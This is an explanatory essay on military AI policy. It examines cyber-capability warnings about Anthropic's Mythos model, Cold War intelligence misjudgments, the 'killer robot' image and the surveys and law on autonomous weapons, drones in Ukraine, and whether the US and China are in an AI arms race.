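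Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so the company's warning deserved the same scrutiny as the Air Force's forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this skill. Epoch could not tell how much Mythos had improved on its predecessors at finding flaws.

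The evidence about Mythos is much better than what Clarke and Knake had. They asked readers to trust anonymous sources, whereas outsiders could examine what Mythos had done and reach a mixed verdict. Later in 2026, AI models entered real systems during tests, which also showed that such abilities work outside the laboratory. Brito and Watkins asked in 2011 for evidence that people could verify, and by 2026 some of it existed. Their scepticism was justified when they wrote, but anyone who cites it now to dismiss cyber warnings has to account for the newer evidence.

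The new evidence concerns what AI models can do, which is only one part of a forecast. A model that can write an attack makes serious attacks cheaper and possible for more people. How much damage follows depends on who uses the model, how fast defenders repair their systems, and how long a hacked power station stays offline. No cyber attack has yet come close to the scenario in *Cyber War*. Anthropic's precaution was also modest compared with new bomber fleets. The company delayed general access and gave defenders a head start, then on 9 June released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such a limited measure can be worth taking even if the danger turns out smaller than Anthropic feared.

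### Dangers that American intelligence underestimated

Discounting a warning is not always safe, though a history made up only of false alarms would suggest that it is. The phrase "Pearl Harbor", for example, refers to a real attack that American commanders had failed to expect.

The clearest Cold War example is the CIA's estimate of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1949 the agency thought they would most probably have their first in mid-1953, and could not have one before mid-1950. They tested it on 29 August 1949. Some Americans still found this hard to believe. According to Kaplan, Keith Brewer, who headed naval intelligence, refused for years to accept that the test had taken place. Brewer had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and could not imagine that another country, least of all the Soviet Union, had the skill to repeat what he and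 his colleagues had done.

The Navy later produced some of the most accurate forecasts of the missile gap, but analysts elsewhere distrusted them, partly because Brewer and his service had been so wrong about the bomb. A record on one threat, whether good or bad, is a poor guide to accuracy on the next. When *Cyber War* appeared, a reviewer in the *New York Times* set aside doubts about its scenarios by pointing out that Clarke had given early warning of al-Qaeda, though that warning was not evidence about power grids.

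In the 1970s critics accused the CIA of overcorrecting. Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that it now systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployments. The agencies did underestimate how quickly Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate and carrying more warheads, but they were right about other programmes. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let groups of outside experts examine the secret evidence and write competing assessments. The best-known group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is usually called Team B.

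Team B concluded that the CIA had seriously understated both Soviet strength and Soviet ambition. Its own weapons forecasts were poor. For example, it expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, later compared Team B's criticisms with the record and found that nearly all of them were wrong and that the errors always exaggerated the danger. The organisers had chosen members who already took an alarming view of the Soviet Union, so the exercise replaced one possible bias with another.

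Pipes maintained that his team, Team B, had been right about the main question, because Soviet generals did plan to win a nuclear war if one broke out. The political scientist Richard Betts thinks the two sides were talking about different things. Soviet military doctrine was offensive, as Team B said, but a plan for fighting a war is weak evidence of a wish to start one. There was also much evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war at almost any cost, as the CIA's defenders said.

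### How far the comparison with AI holds

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, has compared fears about AI with the missile gap. The comparison is most useful where analysts reason in the same way. In the 1950s they could observe a few bombers or tests and some factory space, and guessed the rest by assuming what a hostile government must want and calculating what it could build if it spared no effort. A claim about a rival's AI programme that starts from its supply of computer chips and its presumed ambitions has the same weakness, because it treats what the rival could do as what it will do.

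Other warnings about AI concern how the technology behaves, for example that an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong people or that soldiers will trust a faulty recommendation. The missile gap, by contrast, was a mistake about how many weapons a rival had, and the weapons themselves worked as everyone expected. Engineers can test claims about behaviour on their own side's systems without knowing a foreign government's secrets, so the history of Soviet bombers has little bearing on them.

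The bomber and missile gaps are also a poor sample of warnings about new weapons. People remember them because the errors were large and the true numbers later became public. They seldom remember forecasts that were roughly right, such as the one for medium-range missiles in Europe. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often such warnings prove false, and so cannot show how likely a particular warning about AI is to be wrong.

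AI forecasts may also differ from the missile forecasts in timing. The missile forecasts were about three years too early, and the United States lost little safety by waiting for better information. But the Soviets had an atomic bomb about four years before the date the CIA considered most likely, and the jump that Epoch AI measured in Mythos also came sooner than the trend suggested. A government that treats every AI forecast as premature because the missile forecasts were is assuming, without evidence, that the errors will be in the same direction again.

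The hardest difference to overcome is that a rival's AI capabilities are harder to verify than its missiles were. A missile complex of the 1960s was large, stayed in one place and took about two years to build, so satellites could show whether a rival had built one. Photographs can show a data centre, but not what the models inside it can do. Outside experts can test a model when its maker gives them access, as with many commercial systems, but they have no such access to a rival state's military models. A rival that wants to look strong also has the same reason to exaggerate as Khrushchev had.

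## How did the killer robot become the image of military AI, and is it a fair one?

In *The Terminator* (1984), a hostile computer network sends a humanoid machine back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. The film and its sequels combined the fear that weapons will choose whom to kill with the fear that machines will develop their own aims and turn on their makers. Different evidence is needed to assess each fear, and people who argue over whether the image suits military AI often have only one of them in mind.

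### From the cinema to the United Nations

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The following April it joined other groups in launching the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The groups wanted a name that would draw attention to a complicated subject, and newspapers soon illustrated the story with pictures from the Terminator films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She cites a 2014 post by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

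Reynolds (2023) recounts in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that American defence leaders borrowed from the same films. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", asking how anyone would know what was in the mind of an intelligent machine that could kill. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Campaigners used the image to argue for a ban, but Work used it to express a worry about falling behind, so a frightening image of a weapon can also help make the case for building it.

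AI researchers joined the debate in July 2015 with a less cinematic example. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) described small armed helicopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and feared they would become the Kalashnikovs of the future because they need no rare materials and any significant military power could mass-produce them. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The signatories included 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people, according to an early count by the Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies.

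In November 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and shown to diplomats at a UN meeting in Geneva. Palm-sized drones use face recognition to find their victims and kill them with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers use them to murder politicians and then students. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, objected that the plot required governments to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to develop any defence. Russell and three co-authors published a rebuttal. By then both sides were arguing about cheap machines that follow their programming rather than a robot revolt.

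### What the Pentagon's scientific advisers thought in 2017

The closest thing to an official American view at the time came from JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government. Its January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence "uninformed", according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. The report traced these fears to predictions about artificial general intelligence, which JASON considered a small area of research with more publicity than results. It therefore advised the Pentagon to spend modestly on general AI and significantly support AI that helps people do their work.

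JASON also suggested that the Pentagon might be adding to the public's confusion by speaking of "autonomous weapons". "Autonomy" can mean freedom of will, as in a person, or merely the ability to follow complicated rules in response to sensors, as in "automatic". Existing weapons had only the second kind, and the panel wrote that they were "not even a small step" towards the first, in passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

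The report was only advisory, and JASON received only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics. Another government-sponsored study in 2017, written for the research agency of the US intelligence services, disagreed and described an existential threat from general AI or superintelligence as "speculative but plausible", as The Washington Times (2017) reported. JASON's judgment also depended on general AI being a minor field that was making little progress. That description no longer fits in 2026, when the largest AI companies are openly trying to build general AI.

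JASON was much more worried about ordinary engineering problems. It described neural networks, the technology behind most recent AI, as "almost unknowably intricate" and liable to fail in ways people have little intuition for. It doubted that anyone could yet verify such systems well enough to rely on them in lethal weapons. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Motherboard that he agreed an existential threat was unlikely in the near term, but still considered autonomous weapons a "crucial" and imminent problem. The campaigners' main argument was about these weapons, so JASON's dismissal of a machine uprising did not answer it.

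### Does the image change what people think?

In December 2018, Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22% supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Critics of the campaign said that films and a frightening name had manufactured this opposition. Researchers can test this charge of threat inflation.

Kevin Young and Carpenter published an experiment in 2018 on whether science fiction affects people's views on autonomous weapons, and summarised it for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The experiment also tested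 whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the label nor the reminder had a statistically significant effect on the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition, but they were a small group.

With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily miss a shift of up to about six percentage points, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. It also measured only the immediate effect of a label or a reminder. By 2018 Americans had known the Terminator for more than thirty years, and without a comparison group that had never heard of it, the experiment could not show whether decades of films had made everyone slightly more fearful. Still, few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words.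 Carpenter had concluded from an earlier survey that campaigners were channelling a fear that already existed, although the name "killer robots" did seem to affect media coverage.

Support for autonomous weapons depends more on the circumstances in which people imagine them than on the name. In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published a survey experiment whose participants were easy to recruit rather than representative of the country. Without context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was significantly higher among participants who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual".

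His result mattered for a legal argument about the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. Human Rights Watch had argued that killer robots offend that conscience, but Horowitz thought it was too early to say so. Carpenter replied on the Duck of Minerva blog that he had given people reasons to approve of the weapons but no matching reasons to disapprove, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She argued that polls that assume a weapon works measure how far people will bend their principles for a practical gain. Horowitz (2016) answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had left out the negative descriptions because Carpenter's survey had already shown that people start out opposed, and he wanted to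 know how firm that opposition was. He also pointed out that people who tell pollsters they oppose autonomous weapons may simply dislike weapons in general.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (*Security Studies*, 2023) avoided this last problem by making people choose between two armed drones. The researchers told 999 American adults about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot picks the target, or one whose computer does. Everyone read that civilians might die by mistake, but the researchers varied what else they said about the risk. Only 7% of those given no further information preferred the autonomous drone.

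People who read that both drones carried the same risk had about twice the odds of choosing the autonomous one. The odds rose another tenfold when it was slightly less likely to hit civilians. Starting from 7%, these ratios imply that roughly 13% chose it at equal risk and about 60% when it was slightly safer. Making it much safer added little, so a substantial minority still refused it. In a separate survey, 300 people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time, against 37% for the piloted drone. Telling participants that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

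Opposition to killer robots is therefore strong at first and partly depends on a belief about accuracy that engineers could one day prove wrong. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, similarly find in two American surveys that moral conviction is common but some people's attitudes depend on results, especially whether civilians are safer.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the newest evidence of how widespread the fear is. It reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes on satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the lowest average rating in all nine countries,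 but that average was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less willing than others to accept military AI in general. Their objection had almost no connection with the combined acceptance score for all six uses, and about eight times as strong a connection with the score for the fully autonomous weapon. If the killer robot had shaped how the public sees military AI as a whole, these people should have been less willing to accept the other uses too.

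Respondents who saw AI as more dangerous to society were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They may have thought their country could not leave such a powerful technology to its rivals, as Work's remark implied. Or they may have seen AI as important in both good and bad ways. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations, but this one does not support the idea that people who are alarmed about AI will automatically oppose its military use.

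### Has the image narrowed the law?

Reynolds argues that talk of Terminators hides the less exciting ways AI affects killing, such as data analysis and decision support. A related legal complaint is that rules aimed at fully autonomous machines leave out software that recommends targets to a person. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contends that thresholds such as "full autonomy" exclude most systems that armed forces use now or will have soon. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. China proposed similar wording to the UN in 2018, and a government could accept a ban on weapons defined this way without giving up any weapons it already has.

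The American definition is far broader. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and critics complain that this might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The weapons it describes are closer to the open letter's armed helicopter than to a Terminator. But it still covers only weapons that act without a human decision, so it excludes a program that lists targets for an officer to approve.

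The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, only partly supports the complaint. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", sets standards for testing, and requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Because it is a policy, not a statute, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

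The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Functions listed in this category include pointing out possible targets to the operator, ranking them and guiding a weapon through its final approach. The directive therefore covers software that recommends targets when it is part of a weapon system. However, semi-autonomous weapons usually do not need the senior review, and the directive contains little about a separate intelligence program that recommends a building to a planning staff, who then send an ordinary bomber.

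At the UN, governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. *Algorithmic Aversion?* attributes the lack of substantive progress up to 2023 to a growing divide between states interested in the technology's benefits and those worried about its human cost. In late 2023 the parties told the group to draw up the elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. The draft the group discussed in 2025 described a weapon that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. Target recommendation was again outside the main definition. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others accept.

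Films don't explain this gap well. Talks under a treaty about particular weapons would focus on weapons whatever campaigners called them, and negotiators favour a narrow subject because they can agree on it more easily. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly opened a broader discussion of AI in the military domain, which can include decision support but has produced no binding rules. Under existing law, whoever orders an attack must still distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions, whether a colleague or a computer recommended the target. But there are no specific rules on how to test targeting software or how thoroughly an officer must check its output.

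Simmons-Edler and colleagues would close the gap with two conditions. A system would receive extra oversight if it cannot work without modern AI methods that carry risks such as misidentifying targets, and if the AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human supervision. This rule would cover the recommendation software, but also many other programs, and such a broad rule is harder to enforce and easier for governments to refuse. A campaign to ban one recognisable kind of weapon would cover fewer systems but have a better chance of reaching agreement.

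### The complaint that the image puts people off useful tools

Defence officials and analysts have complained that the same image makes people too suspicious of military AI. An expert featured in Defense News' *How the myth of ‘killer robots’ challenges AI integration* blames the Hollywood notion of machines rising up for people's reluctance to adopt the technology. Jack Shanahan, the general who later compared fears of AI with the missile gap, told Congress while still serving that nobody believed in the technology until they had seen it work, and that people had to accept it was "real and not just science fiction". He was complaining about disbelief more than fear, but disbelief would also hold back adoption, because soldiers will not ask for a tool they think is fictional.

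In *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI*, Connolly extends the argument to industry. She maintains that images of threatening robots, together with the Pentagon's opaque policy, made it harder for the Pentagon to work with technology companies when its AI research was mostly about dull jobs such as sifting drone footage and predicting repairs. This does not explain the best-known refusal well. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let it lapse. The protesters knew that the software did not fire anything. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", an objection people could hold without any influence from science fiction.

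Nobody seems to have measured how much the image slows adoption within armed forces, so the claim rests on the impressions of people who want faster adoption. Carpenter's first survey found that most of the military personnel surveyed opposed fully autonomous weapons, but we can infer little from that about whether they would use a program that sorts reports. Civilians, at least, distinguish between the two, judging by the nine-country survey. Soldiers also have good reasons to distrust a new system that are unrelated to films, such as its failure in the last exercise. A commander who blames all reluctance on the Terminator may overlook a correct warning about the system.

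### How close the image is to the drones in Ukraine

The best argument for the image is that machines that pick a target and attack it already exist. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, searches for enemy radar signals after launch and dives at the source, and its operators cannot call it off once it has found a match. Radars are easy for software to recognise and rarely surrounded by look-alikes. Newer work is moving towards vehicles and people, which are much harder to recognise. Campaigners could reasonably raise the alarm before such weapons were common, because governments find it easier to give up a weapon that their armies do not yet depend on.

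Jungherr and colleagues note that by 2026 autonomous drones and ground robots had become an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia and a source of tactical advantage. That year the Pentagon quarrelled publicly with Anthropic over limits the company wanted on military uses of its AI. But "autonomous" covers a wide range of machines, and most of those in Ukraine automate only part of an attack.

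The main reason for automating them is jamming. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its video, and both sides transmit radio noise to cut the connection, which often fails anyway when the drone drops behind trees or buildings near its target. Engineers therefore added software that lets the pilot mark a vehicle on the screen and have the drone follow it and steer into it, even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that such functions could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The table shows how the work was typically divided on such a drone.

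| Step in the attack | Who or what usually performs it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to attack and where to search | A person |
| Flying to the area | A pilot, sometimes with software that navigates by landmarks when satellite signals fail |
| Spotting possible targets | A pilot, sometimes with software that highlights vehicles or people on the video |
| Choosing the target | A pilot |
| Steering through the last few hundred metres | Software |

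A drone that works this way is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because a person has selected the target. But once the signal is gone, the pilot cannot cancel the attack if a civilian steps into view or the drone switches to the wrong vehicle. Many other drones in the war have no such software. Some trail a fibre-optic cable that cannot be jammed, so the pilot stays in control to the end. Russia's long-range Geran-2 drones have mostly flown to coordinates that people chose before launch.

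A few systems go further. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, has been widely used in Ukraine and, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, has AI-based autonomous targeting. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that its drones had already carried out small-scale attacks without human oversight. Outsiders can seldom check such claims, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to make them. The public evidence for occasional use of full autonomy is stronger than the evidence for routine use.

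The 2015 open letter was fairly accurate by this comparison. It correctly predicted that the technology would arrive within years and be cheap. It also warned that terrorists and warlords would buy autonomous weapons on the black market, but there is much less evidence of that so far. Even the Terminator resembles real weapons in that it kills the wrong people. In the first film it kills two other women named Sarah Connor, then mistakes the heroine's flatmate for her and kills her too. A real targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, which puts bystanders and the operator's own side in danger too.

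The image is more misleading about control. Film robots are either under human control or free of it, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that some drones can switch between waiting for a person's approval and attacking on their own, depending on the mission. An inspector examining one on the ground could establish that it could select its own targets, but might not be able to tell whether it had done so on its last flight.

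## Are the United States and China in an AI arms race?

People who want more military AI and people who want less both speak of an "AI arms race". The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Five years later Will Roper, then in charge of buying equipment for the US Air Force, told Americans to hurry because they might fall behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes both and rejects the phrase.

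The phrase "AI arms race" conflates three claims about the United States and China: that they are racing to outspend each other on military AI, to put AI to use, and to build AGI first. Any of these could be true without the others. China could, for example, spread AI through its armed forces quickly while showing little interest in AGI.

### Military spending

An arms race is abnormally fast military growth by two or more rivals, each driven by the other. Scharre bases his definition on conditions that the political scientist Michael Wallace set out in 1979. Military spending must grow abnormally fast in both countries at the same time, because of their rivalry and not unrelated domestic causes. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and each must shape its foreign and defence policy largely around the other.

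Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10%, which can reach 20 or 25%. Britain and Germany built warships at that pace before the First World War. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually rapid growth. A country that is only modernising its forces is not in an arms race by this standard, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

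Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and policy but clearly failed the one on spending. He relied on an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a research and news service, that the Pentagon spent $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget, on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020. Doubling that amount in a single year would have increased the Pentagon's whole budget by less than 1%.

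That estimate is now out of date. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, gave autonomy its own section for the first time, according to a senior official in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The $13.4 billion total included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

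The total includes vehicles that a person steers remotely, so it is not a measure of AI spending. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, nevertheless described it as a budget line for "autonomy and AI systems". *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows that the money was spread across many lines.

The request for fiscal 2027 was far larger. The *Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, requests $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect the services' sensors, commanders and weapons. It requests another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The table compares these figures with the earlier ones.

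| Figure | Amount | What it counts | Share of the military budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2020 | $5 billion | AI-related research and development | 0.7% |
| Autonomy request for 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, and related technology | 1.3% |
| AI request for 2027 | $58.5 billion | Computing centres, AI tools, research, and command networks | 4.0% |
| The same, without the new computing centres | $12.5 billion | AI tools, research, and command networks | 0.9% |
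| Autonomy request for 2027 | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, with factories and logistics | 3.7% |
| The same, without the one-off drone fund | $14.8 billion | Mostly continuing programmes | 1.0% |

Other totals overlap with these, so adding them together counts many of the same dollars twice. The "over $74 billion" for drones in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes defences against enemy drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", which includes much of the drone money and most of the AI money.

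A good deal of the money would go to things other than AI. The computing centres would take $46 billion. A programme called Drone Dominance would take $53.6 billion, including $16.9 billion for uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion would go to the software and control systems that let machines operate together.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a little-known office that tests drones. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had in 2026.

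But Congress would still have to approve this money. The Pentagon requested the $46 billion for computing and, according to the Congressional Research Service, nearly all of the Drone Dominance money as "mandatory" funding, outside the annual defence bill. That funding would have to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The mandatory request totalled $350 billion. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November 2026 that a package of that size was "not going to happen".

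In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, senators proposed to save part of the mandatory request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the annual bill, much of it for munitions, missile defence and F-35 fighters. Their bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against drones, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group. That is a large increase for an office that had less than $250 million, but a small fraction of what the Pentagon had requested.

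Wallace's test applies to the whole military budget, and the United States has come close to his threshold or passed it. The department's total rose 17%, from $861.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026. The full request for 2027 would add another 44%. If Congress grants the $1.1 trillion requested in ordinary funding but none of the other $350 billion, the increase will be only 9%. Growth over the two years would then average 13% a year, or roughly 10% after inflation of about 3%.

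China has not matched that pace, at least officially. Its published military budget rose by 7.2% in each of the three years to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Foreign analysts believe that China spends much more than it publishes, but that would not show that its spending is growing faster than the official figures suggest.

Rivalry with China does not seem to explain most of the American increase either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first, but it also cites Russia, Iran, North Korea and the shortage of munitions that American operations in 2026 exposed. Rogers spoke of a hole in the budget "that Venezuela and Iran have created". The Pentagon cited the lessons of recent wars to justify buying small drones. Its mandatory request included $36 billion for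 housing, other buildings and school vouchers.

Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, although his reason is weaker. In 2021 the Pentagon spent too little on AI for an arms race to be plausible. In 2026 it asked for nearly 8% of a much larger budget for AI and autonomy together, and only Congress's reluctance has kept the amount small. If Congress approved the full request and China responded with a comparable increase, the two countries would come much closer to meeting Wallace's definition.

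### Is AI a weapon at all?

Another objection to the phrase does not depend on how much the two governments spend. Heather Roff, a scholar of military technology, wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre, who quotes her, explains that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Most of its uses are civilian, and the largest long-term gains in national power may come from those.

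He illustrates this with the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7% in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Industrial countries became strong because they used engines and machines throughout their economies, not only in their armies.

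James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank that works on Europe and its alliance with the United States, argues that it is harder to tell who is ahead in AI than in earlier arms races, when people could count battleships or missiles. AI has many possible measures, such as researchers, chips, private investment and military systems in use, and there is so little agreement on which of them matter that selected figures can support almost any story. Lewis thinks the figures are mixed but favour the United States. He also says that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

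Calling the competition an arms race suggests that the remedy is either to build more weapons than the rival or to agree on limits. Neither is an obvious response to a technology that hospitals and banks also use. Lewis argues that the United States would gain more by speeding up research than by trying to hinder China.

The objection is weaker for some kinds of military AI than for others. Attack drones are weapons that governments can count. Civilian and military investment are also hard to separate. Scharre leaves private spending out of his comparison because companies put most of it into products other than weapons. That is correct as accounting, but a model that a company built for ordinary programmers may also be good at breaking into computer systems, as Anthropic's Mythos was. Military budgets can therefore understate how quickly a country's military capabilities are growing.

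### Putting AI to use in the armed forces

Scharre kept to his view in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the precise academic sense, but that the two countries were certainly competing to adopt AI. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, calls this an "adoption competition" in her summary and puts AI's share of the American defence budget at roughly 1%. The interview took place six months before the Pentagon published its budget request for 2027.

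In his account, armies usually gain an advantage by working out how to use a technology, as they had to with tanks and aircraft, rather than by getting it first or having the best version. An army could buy excellent software and gain little because its data are disorganised, its officers do not trust the results, or its units still fight as they did before.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who has compared fears about AI with the missile gap, gives some support to this account. He set up and led Project Maven and the Joint AI Center, two Pentagon organisations that put AI into service. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), he told senators that the Pentagon was still struggling to move from individual AI projects to widespread use, and that in his experience the Chinese military faced similar difficulties. He rejected any suggestion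 that the United States had lost an AI race. In July 2025 he again disputed the arms race narrative in an interview that the Center for a New American Security lists as *Scaling Laws* (2025).

In the same testimony, Shanahan said that a country that adopted AI quickly and thoroughly might gain decisive advantages, and he asked for substantially more money. His complaint is about how little each side knows about the other. He recommended that American intelligence agencies keep an up-to-date comparison of the United States, China and Russia, covering funding, military reorganisation and progress. The argument over the missile gap ended when satellites and a spy provided that kind of evidence.

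There is good evidence that China's armed forces want to adopt AI. Chinese military writers expect warfare to become "intelligentised", meaning that AI will shape how commanders gather information, decide and fight. The government's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as on the horizon. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college in Nanjing, wrote that AI would disrupt the rules of warfare. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

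The Chinese military has also bought AI systems. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Public contracts leave out secret programmes, so the true amount was probably higher.

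Purchases are better evidence of military capability than theories of future war, because an officer can write about intelligentised warfare without having any of the equipment. Such writing is also weak evidence of what China's leaders intend, just as Soviet doctrine was weak evidence of Soviet intentions in the Team B dispute.

Some Americans argue that China will automate more readily than the United States because an authoritarian government does not trust its own people. But serving and former Chinese officers told Scharre that AI systems make mistakes and that people should supervise them, and they wanted firm control from the top. Officers who meet American researchers may not be typical, and they have reasons to sound responsible. Scharre worries that the Chinese military could accept unreliable systems because it feels behind, or because China's leader, Xi Jinping, has ordered a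 quick result.

If "race" means only that each side wants to adopt AI faster than the other, the word is fair. Officials in Washington use it that way, and in its January 2026 AI memo the Pentagon pressed the armed forces to move faster. But nobody has a reliable measure of who is ahead, and the contest has no end point at which the slower side loses.

### The race to AGI

A race to AGI would have something closer to a finish line, because people who believe in such a race think the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead. Whether that lead would have the military value they expect is a separate question, but the evidence available now can show whether China's government is trying to reach AGI first.

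Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) examines Chinese policy and finds little sign of a race. The AI+ initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is meant to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China's leaders made a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", with no date or target.

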